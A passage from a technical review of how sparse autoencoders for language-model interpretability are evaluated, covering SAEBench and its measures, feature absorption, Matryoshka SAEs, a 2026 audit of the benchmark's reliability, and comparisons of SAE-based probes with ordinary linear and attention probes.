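The team then tried to make the same changes with SAE latents. A search picked whichever latents brought the activations closest to the target, regardless of what they seemed to mean, and it could choose different ones for every sentence. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind could change the order with two to six latents, but could change the predicted name only slightly. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 latents or more, and these edits could replace nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. The web-text SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task sentences with their directions frozen at random values.

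These SAEs were not especially good. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned them thoroughly, and most of those trained on web text recovered between 40 and 90% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces activations with their average. A better SAE might have done better on both measures. Many of the latents were also interpretable and matched earlier findings about how GPT-2 small solves the task, which suggests that a latent can be easy to describe without giving much control over the model.

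One of their findings bears on reconstruction in general. In one part of the model, both names affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many clear latents for the predicted name and few for the repeated one. The predicted name's features were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, more latents for the repeated name appeared. This makes sense if training aims to reduce squared error, since missing a large feature adds more error than missing a small one, even when the model relies on both.

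In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the models' activations, so the team already had a list of plausible features. Chess has 768, one for each kind of piece on each square.

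They proposed two measures, both based on the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. Coverage finds the best single latent for each feature and averages the scores. Board reconstruction collects latents that were right at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, and uses them together to work out the positions in another 1,000. The best results were:

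| | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly picked up something the models had learned. But their coverage was only about half that of the probes, even though the latents together could recover most of the board. One likely reason is that many latents fire for a particular arrangement of pieces. Such a latent reliably indicates, for example, a knight on f3, but misses most other positions with a knight there. The probes also had the advantage of training on labels, which the SAEs did not have.

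Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, so they could also check whether the curve of loss recovered against L0 was a good guide to quality. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the curve, but the larger ones did better on both new measures. Both measures were highest near the bend in the curve, where extra active latents stop improving the reconstruction much and where researchers already believed the best SAEs were. The curve was a fair guide to how sparse an SAE should be, but it did not show a real difference between sizes. The team acknowledged that they had chosen the features themselves and had not tested whether the latents were useful for anything.

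In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether latents could separate two related facts. If some latents hold a city's country and others its continent, then copying the country latents from Tokyo to Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. For each SAE, they trained a selector to choose which latents to copy. They did the same for neurons and, as an upper limit, for directions learned from labelled examples of the task. The score averages how often the targeted fact changed correctly and how often the other fact stayed the same.

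Across two layers, the learned directions scored 94 to 96, and neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to improve on, scored 71 to 73. OpenAI's TopK SAE roughly matched the neurons, at 70 to 73, but the other three SAEs scored lower. A standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher at the time, scored 43 to 64, and two SAEs from Apollo Research scored 39 to 59. Some of the SAEs did worse than leaving the activations unchanged, which would score at least 50 because the fact that should stay the same always would. The test was small, however, with 40 cities and one old model.

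Poor reconstruction explains part of the result. In the earlier of the two layers, the model was right about only half of the cities when its activations were replaced with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, while the TopK SAE preserved about 95% of its answers. Chaudhary and Geiger noted that the design with the best reconstruction-sparsity curve had also done best on their test. But in the later layer, the Apollo SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output, kept 61 to 84% of the answers and scored only 39 to 44 on the test. Their latents retained much of the model's information about the cities but did not separate country from continent.

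## SAEBench and the audit of its measures

The 2024 tests with known answers used different models, SAEs and scores, so it was hard to tell whether an SAE that did well on one would do well on another. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues released a trial version of SAEBench, a set of tests that researchers can run on any SAE. The full version, with eight measures, followed in March 2025. The team argued that researchers should use several measures because no single one was good enough. They especially wanted more downstream tasks, which are tasks one can state without mentioning interpretability, such as removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

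SAEBench also trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs under matching conditions, using Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Four of the designs were the standard ReLU design and the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs that had been compared on reconstruction in 2024. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. P-annealing changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it gradually comes closer to counting active latents. The seventh design, the Matryoshka SAE, is meant to reduce feature absorption. Each design was trained at three sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and at six levels of L0. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

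### Measures of reconstruction, description and detection

Two of the eight measures, loss recovered and an automated interpretability score, were already in wide use. SAEBench plots loss recovered against L0. For the interpretability score, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini describes each of 1,000 latents and then predicts which of 14 new passages will make the latent fire. The latent fires in four of the passages, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the latent did not fire in any of the random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 80% is only about nine points above that baseline.

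Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a human-labelled concept. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a nurse's biography or a positive product review, from five datasets. They averaged each latent's activation over a passage and fitted k-sparse probes with one, two and five latents, concentrating on the single-latent probes.

### Measures that intervene on latents

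RAVEL, short for "Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models", tests whether latents separate different facts about the same thing. Chaudhary and Geiger had run a version of it on GPT-2 small, copying latents from one city to another. The SAEBench version also covers Nobel laureates. The score is the average of cause (how often the intended fact changes) and isolation (how often the other facts stay the same).

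The unlearning measure follows a method that Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who later worked on SAEBench, published in 2024. Researchers look for latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia articles. They pick 10 or 20 of these latents and set them to a large negative value whenever they fire, to try to make the model fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that it could answer before. They test several settings and discard any that lower accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography, below 99%. The SAE's score comes from the remaining setting with the fewest correct biology answers. Gemma 2 2B knew enough to make this test meaningful for only one of the existing question sets. SAEs from late layers scored close to zero whatever their size.

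Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts depend on different latents. Researchers train a linear probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and attorneys. They then set the latents that matter most for one class to zero and measure every probe's accuracy again. TPP is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the score is 0.18.

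Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE can help remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. It automates SHIFT, a technique in which a person reads the latents and decides which to remove. In one SAEBench task, researchers train a linear probe to distinguish professors from nurses using data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns gender along with profession. They then test the probe on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

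Suppose the probe is right about 95% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 35% of the female professors and male nurses. Its overall accuracy is 65%. A probe trained on balanced data gets 95%. The researchers find the 20 latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, set them to zero, and run the biased probe again. It now gets 85% of the first two groups right and 65% of the others, or 75% overall. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieved:

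SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of the unbiased probe − accuracy before)

= (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.33

A high score requires a small group of latents to contain most of the information about gender and little about profession. In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero rather than to extreme values, because pushing a few latents to extremes can change a model's behaviour even when many other latents carry the same concept. They tried zeroing between 5 and 500 latents but based their main results on 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

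### Feature absorption

The eighth measure tests for feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so if a model has a feature for each, both are active when a text mentions a pig. An SAE with a latent for each feature would need both latents to represent the pig. It can use only one by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and keeping the mammal latent off. The mammal latent then fires for dogs, whales and bats but not for pigs. Someone who looked only at examples where it fires would probably not notice that pigs are missing.

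Training encourages absorption because it lowers the loss. Suppose mammals appear in 25% of texts and pigs in 5%, and the two features are perpendicular and have strength 1 when present. Separate latents and absorption both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption uses fewer active latents. With separate latents, the average number active is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, only one latent fires for each text about a mammal, so the average is 0.25. Absorption also lowers the older penalty on total activation. The combined pig-and-mammal vector has length √2, or about 1.41, so the average total activation is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, compared with 0.30 for separate latents.

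In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tried this on artificial data with four features, two of which had these frequencies. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the rarer of those two features could occur only with the more common one, the SAE absorbed the more common feature.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. One latent fired on most tokens beginning with "s", but on "short" a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar as the main latent's to the direction of a "starts with S" probe. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the probe's direction as the main latent did on other words. Deleting the "short" latent made the model much worse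 at naming the word's first letter, but deleting it had little effect if the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. Absorption would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use a latent to detect deceptive behaviour, because the latent would fail to activate in cases that nobody could predict from its description.

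SAEBench also measures absorption with first letters. For each token that a linear probe classifies correctly, it calculates how much of the letter's direction comes from the letter's main latents and how much from others. If the main latents contribute 3 units and the others contribute 1, the absorption score is 1/4. The 2024 version counted only cases where the main latents were inactive and one other latent clearly dominated. It also did not work in roughly the last third of the model's layers, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

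### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by training several SAEs inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it:

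loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents, and the other reconstructions are defined the same way. The full loss also has a term to revive dead latents. Suppose the mammal latent is among the first 2,048 and the pig latent is not. If the mammal latent stayed off for pigs, the smallest SAE's reconstruction would lack the mammal direction, which would increase the first term. The mammal latent therefore has to fire for pigs too. Absorption can still reduce the loss when both latents are in the same group.

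At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, so it would have ranked lower in 2024, when SAEs were compared on reconstruction. Training also took about 50% longer. The early latents have to be general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that training does not guarantee the same features in every run.

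### What SAEBench found

At L0s between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On the project's website, Karvonen and colleagues describe the sparse probing result as only "near best". At L0s below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on the reconstruction curve, and BatchTopK SAEs ranked first. A researcher choosing by the curve would have passed over the design that did best on most of the other tests. But the Matryoshka lead often disappeared at L0s above 200. Matryoshka SAEs also had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents concepts like professions more weakly.

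The original ReLU design did worse than the other designs on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so the newer designs improved on more than reconstruction. But large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best on sparse probing with one latent. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing were often hard to tell apart on the new measures, even though their reconstruction curves clearly differed at low L0.

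Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had higher automated interpretability scores, but most designs got worse at separating concepts as they grew. Absorption increased in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most when the team removed 20 latents. Twenty latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE, but SCR still fell with size in most designs when the team removed more, so they suspected that larger SAEs were dividing concepts among too many latents.

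No single L0 was best on every measure. Low values often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were highest above 400, well outside the usual range. The team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

In the trial version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the team presented the difference as a hidden drawback of pursuing better reconstruction. But with improved training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. The team concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had scored well on absorption because many of their latents were dead.

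SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so the SAE that scores highest may still do worse than a method that doesn't use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that such methods do better on several of the tasks, but kept those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities. On RAVEL, for instance, directions learned from labelled examples scored 0.87, while a Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71 in a later test.

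SAEBench also does not combine its eight scores into one. The scores have different scales and amounts of noise, and people want SAEs for different purposes, so any weighting would be arbitrary. A single number would also hide conflicts such as the one between reconstruction and absorption.

### Rerunning the same tests

Karvonen and colleagues warned that some of their results were noisy, partly because the tests that use labels covered few concepts. Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, published an audit of it in May 2026. The audit covers automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

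Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as which examples the test uses. Any differences between the five scores were therefore noise. If s is their standard deviation, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 times that amount to be significant at the usual 95% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

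smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.74 and another 0.72, a single run of each can't show which is better. The same formula gives these results for other measures:

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
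| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

The smallest difference that TPP can reliably detect is larger than the TPP score itself. SCR is much less noisy. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR, which would be about 0.08 or more for a score near 0.26, so noise between runs is unlikely to explain that lead.

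RAVEL's low noise is a little surprising, because the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02. Their errors must largely cancel. This would happen if, on some runs, the procedure selected latents that changed more of the intended facts but also disturbed more of the others.

Repeating a test reduces the smallest difference it can reliably detect. With three runs per SAE, the formula gives about 2.3s, or 0.020 for sparse probing with one latent. (Chanin gives 1.6s, which would be right only if s were known exactly.) These figures cover only the noise in the test, not the differences between SAEs that result from training the same design twice.

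### Following SAEs through training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. A good measure should generally rise as an SAE learns. RAVEL, automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing did. TPP and SCR often fell, depending on how many latents the test removed. With 50 or more removed, both fell in all four SAEs. TPP rose in all four with 10 or fewer removed. SCR with 10 removed fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

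At those settings, a researcher who trusted the scores would conclude that further training was making the SAEs worse. Chanin regards this as a clear sign of a bad measure. But Karvonen and colleagues had noted in the trial version that absorption also increases with training, so an SAE can reconstruct better while its latents become less reliable. A falling score might therefore reflect a real decline. Researchers would need SAEs of known quality to tell whether the fault lies in the measure or the SAEs.

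The four SAEs in this test differed greatly, but researchers often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, and trained each version three times with different random seeds. For each of 34 scores, Chanin worked out how much of the variation came from the version, how much from the seed, and how much from changes between points in the same run.

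Only seven of the 34 scores depended on the version clearly enough to rule out chance. Four were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the angle between the original and reconstructed activations, and the share of latents that were not dead. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one and with five latents. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. That can easily happen by chance when four versions are equally good, but these versions did differ, since their order by squared error was the same for every seed.

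The measures also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 among the Matryoshka versions. In one case, sparse probing with one latent and with ten gave partly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.4.

### Testing the measures on known features

To get SAEs of known quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built for this purpose. It has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. About 10,880 of the features form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Children of the same parent are never active together. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, too few to represent all the features, because a real model probably also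 has more features than any SAE has latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured success in two ways. They paired latents with true features and averaged how closely their directions matched, and they computed an F1 score for whether each latent fired when, and only when, its feature was active. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite their poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained on labels reached an F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Matryoshka SAEs were designed for hierarchies like the family trees, which might favour them, but they kept their lead when the team varied the depth of the trees.

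A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. When the team put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained even more of the variance while its latents became worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit the overlaps.

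Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and added a perfect SAE whose directions were exactly those of the 4,096 most common features and whose latents always had the correct activations. Chanin then checked whether artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR ranked the SAEs in the same order as ranking them by how well they matched the true features. The audit could not include RAVEL or automated interpretability because they need real language.

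Sparse probing did fairly well. For features that the SAEs had room to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true match, depending on the task and the number of latents. But with 16 latents and simple tasks, the test was too easy to separate the SAEs. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

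TPP with 10 latents removed had a correlation of −0.03, so it did not indicate quality. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, for rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which is the reverse of what one would want. This supports Chanin's view that TPP is a bad measure.

When 10 latents were removed, SCR had a reasonable correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation became negative with 50 latents removed and reached −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse. A perfect SAE may score poorly because it needs only one latent for a feature such as gender, so removing ten also deletes nine others, some of which the classifier may need.

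SCR's correlation also changed when Chanin altered how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied. With 10 latents removed, it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Those extra tests used only five trained SAEs each, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the main set, the correlation was still positive with 20 latents removed, the setting Karvonen and colleagues had used for their main results, and SCR's worst failures were at settings they had not emphasised.

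### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin also damaged a Gemma Scope SAE on purpose by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents. Each latent still fired on the same text as before, but it now added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The result was useless as a reconstruction, yet three of the six scores hardly changed:

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
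| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. The encoder determines both, so the decoder has no effect on these scores. RAVEL, SCR and TPP change latents and then pass the result through the decoder, so damage to the decoder affects their scores. This matters for steering, in which researchers use a latent's decoder direction to change what a model writes, because a latent could be excellent for detecting a concept but have the wrong direction for producing it.

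Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as the original. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing and 0.69 on automated interpretability. A score of 0.75 on either test is therefore close to what an SAE can get without learning anything. A few months earlier, Korznikov and colleagues had gone further by comparing trained SAEs with ones whose weights were partly frozen at random values.

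### Recommendations and limits

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and to use the basic reconstruction statistics, automated interpretability, RAVEL's combined score and sparse probing (preferably with 113 datasets) instead. Of these, only RAVEL and the reconstruction statistics depend on the decoder, so a researcher who relied on sparse probing alone would leave the decoder, half of the SAE, untested. Even with the most reliable measure, it was hard to tell versions of the same design apart. Chanin suggests improving the other measures by adding more varied datasets, training the probes more carefully and testing comparable latents each time.

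The advice weakens two of the five wins, on SCR and TPP, that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Matryoshka SAEs. The case for the design is still fairly good. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, but a difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is very large, and Matryoshka SAEs also matched known features best on artificial data. They also lead on RAVEL, one of the more reliable measures. Small differences between other designs are much less certain, especially where researchers trained each SAE only once.

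The audit has its own limits. The tests during training used only one language model, and the four very different SAEs had only one training run each. The artificial versions of SCR and TPP used invented features rather than biographies and product reviews, so they may not fail in the same way as the originals. A measure can also pass the audit, by being repeatable, improving with training and agreeing with the truth on artificial data, and still fail to measure what matters in a language model.

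## SAE probes and ordinary probes on 113 datasets

SAEBench mostly ranks SAEs against each other, but Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with methods that don't use SAEs, on probing, which researchers already do. They trained probes on SAE latents and on raw activations for 113 classification tasks to find out whether someone who needs a probe would do better with an SAE. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, wrote that this was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to perform better.

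### Why latents might help a probe

The team expected ordinary probes to do better than SAE probes when there were plenty of correct labels, because an SAE computes its latents from the same activations that an ordinary probe uses and loses some information. The latents could still help if labels are scarce or unreliable.

If a researcher has 20 labelled sentences and the model has about 3,500 activations for each, many sets of probe weights will separate the sentences perfectly, but most will rely on chance features of those sentences. If an SAE has a latent for the concept, a probe limited to 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit such chance features.

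The same reasoning applies when there are enough examples overall but very few positive ones, and when some labels are wrong. A probe built on a latent for ungrammatical text should not easily fit random labelling mistakes, because it has few other latents to fit them with. And if a latent represents the concept itself rather than the way the training examples express it, the probe should keep working when the examples change.

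Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four difficult conditions: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. If SAEs have learned meaningful concepts, their benefit should outweigh the lost information under these conditions.

### The tasks and the probes

The 113 tasks all have yes-or-no answers. Some are simple, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a text. Others are hard even for people, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. In most of the experiments, the probes use only the activations on the last token, which can carry information from the whole text.

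The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The team tried five kinds of baseline on the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the standard linear probe
- logistic regression on a small number of principal components
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
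- a small neural network

Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

The team built the SAE probes as k-sparse probes, using logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The number of latents in the SAE hardly mattered. SAEs with a higher L0, which are less sparse and may be harder to read, made better probes, so the team used the highest L0 available at each size.

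The team picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but they also gave the SAEs an advantage by looking at test results when deciding which ones to use.

### The toolkit test

Someone who needs a probe can try several methods and keep the best. The practical question is whether adding SAE probes to the methods they try improves the result. Kantamneni and colleagues call their version of this test the "quiver of arrows", and it works as follows:

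1. Train every baseline and score it on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training.
2. Keep the baseline with the highest validation AUC, and record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Repeat both steps with the SAE probes added to the list.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The gain from adding an SAE probe to the baselines can be negative. In an invented example, logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher with only the baselines gets a test AUC of 0.89. One who also has the SAE probe picks it because it did better in validation, and gets 0.87, which is 0.02 lower.

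Counting how often an SAE probe scores highest on the test data would be easier, but it would favor SAE probes. Adding them to the baselines can never lower the best test score, so this comparison could never show that they do harm. It would also reward luck. Suppose that five baselines and six SAE probes are all equally good, and that each test score includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best score would be about 0.012 too high among the five baselines and about 0.016 too high among all eleven methods. Adding the SAE probes would therefore seem to improve the score by 0.004, even though they are no better than the baselines.

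Kantamneni and Engels describe being misled in this way. At first they took the highest test score, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

A few months earlier, Kantamneni and Engels had published a more hopeful post based on over 60 datasets. They reported that SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. But a method that wins 27% of the time is useful only if people can tell in advance when it will win. Although SAE probes won more often at small training sizes, they also trailed the baselines by the most there on average. The post now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

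### Results in each condition

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the researchers' procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options.

The team tested scarce labels by using 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, and unbalanced classes by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting, even though the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets.

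The results for the smallest training sets are hard to interpret because many methods get a perfect validation score with a handful of examples, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Many of those choices therefore aren't evidence that the SAE probe was better. The team also compared SAE probes with logistic regression directly, without the toolkit test, and the SAE probes still had a lower average AUC in every condition.

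The toolkit test doesn't work with wrong labels, because the validation labels are wrong too, so the team compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. The probe used 128 latents from the smallest SAE, and the team flipped up to half of the training labels. The SAE probe did worse on average, especially as the errors increased. This reverses the most promising result of the earlier post, in which SAE probes did better on more than 60% of datasets at high error rates. The earlier comparison used an SAE with a million latents, so the change of SAE may explain part of the reversal.

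For the last condition, the team used eight tasks with altered test data, such as texts translated into other languages or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected "living room" almost perfectly in English but had an AUC of only 0.64 on French text, because it did not fire on the French phrase. According to the earlier post, the Gemma SAEs had been trained mostly on English.

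The team also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the change in the data had lowered it by much more. The main problem seems to have been that the relevant latents were too narrow. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAE probes for harmful requests did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar data.

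The team repeated the tests, apart from the one with altered data, on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. SAE probes again gave no overall advantage, though they did well on a few tasks.

### Probes that read every token

An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), had been more favourable to SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of using only the last token. This suits latents because a latent for dangerous pathogens might fire only on the name of a virus early in the prompt.

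Max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by AI, but probes on the last token did better on prompts written by people. The researchers were not sure why. They suggested that max-pooling, which gives the probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, might have let the probe overfit to quirks of the AI-written text. They presented the work as preliminary.

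The SAE probe also did better on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the ordinary probe. This is the opposite of what happened with "living room". The result comes from a single topic, and one possible reason for it is that the Anthropic team trained this SAE mostly on biology data, which may have given it better latents for the subject.

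The ordinary probes in the Anthropic study were at a disadvantage because the researchers max-pooled raw activations in the same way as latents, taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens. If features are directions, one coordinate means little alone. The highest values of different coordinates may also come from different tokens, so the pooled vector may not resemble the activations for any token in the prompt. The researchers suggested trying a more flexible method that learns which tokens to use.

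Kantamneni and colleagues built such a method, an attention probe. It learns two directions, q and v:

aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / (exp(x₁ · q) + exp(x₂ · q) + …)

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + …

Here xₜ is the activation vector for token t. The first line uses q to give each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The second line uses v to score how strongly each token indicates the concept, then takes the weighted average of these scores. An attention probe can therefore give most of the weight to the name of the virus while keeping each token's activations together.

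The team compared these methods on a random selection of tasks. SAE probes using only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of them. Max-pooling raised that to 19.6%, which by itself would have looked like good news for SAEs. When the baselines could also use attention probes, the figure fell to 8.7%. Four of the tasks on which reading the whole text made a visible difference show why. The figures are AUCs:

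| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Best pooled SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

On all four, the pooled SAE probe beat the last-token probe. On the first two, the attention probe did even better, so most or all of the SAE's apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

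These percentages rest on few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60, but their table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. On 21 of the 46, the last-token probe had an AUC of at least 0.99, which left almost no room for an SAE probe to win. A better baseline removed about half of the wins, but the comparison can't establish precisely how often SAE probes still win.

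### Other studies in which SAE probes won

Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, obtained better results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than ordinary probes on the last token, but did worse on sentiment when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing suggested that the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise.

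They also tested "prompted probing", a method that needs no SAE. They added a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the model's activations just before it answered. This worked better than the SAE probes when there were few labels and about as well when there were many. It also generalized better to unfamiliar data, such as text in other languages, where SAE probes sometimes did worse than ordinary ones.

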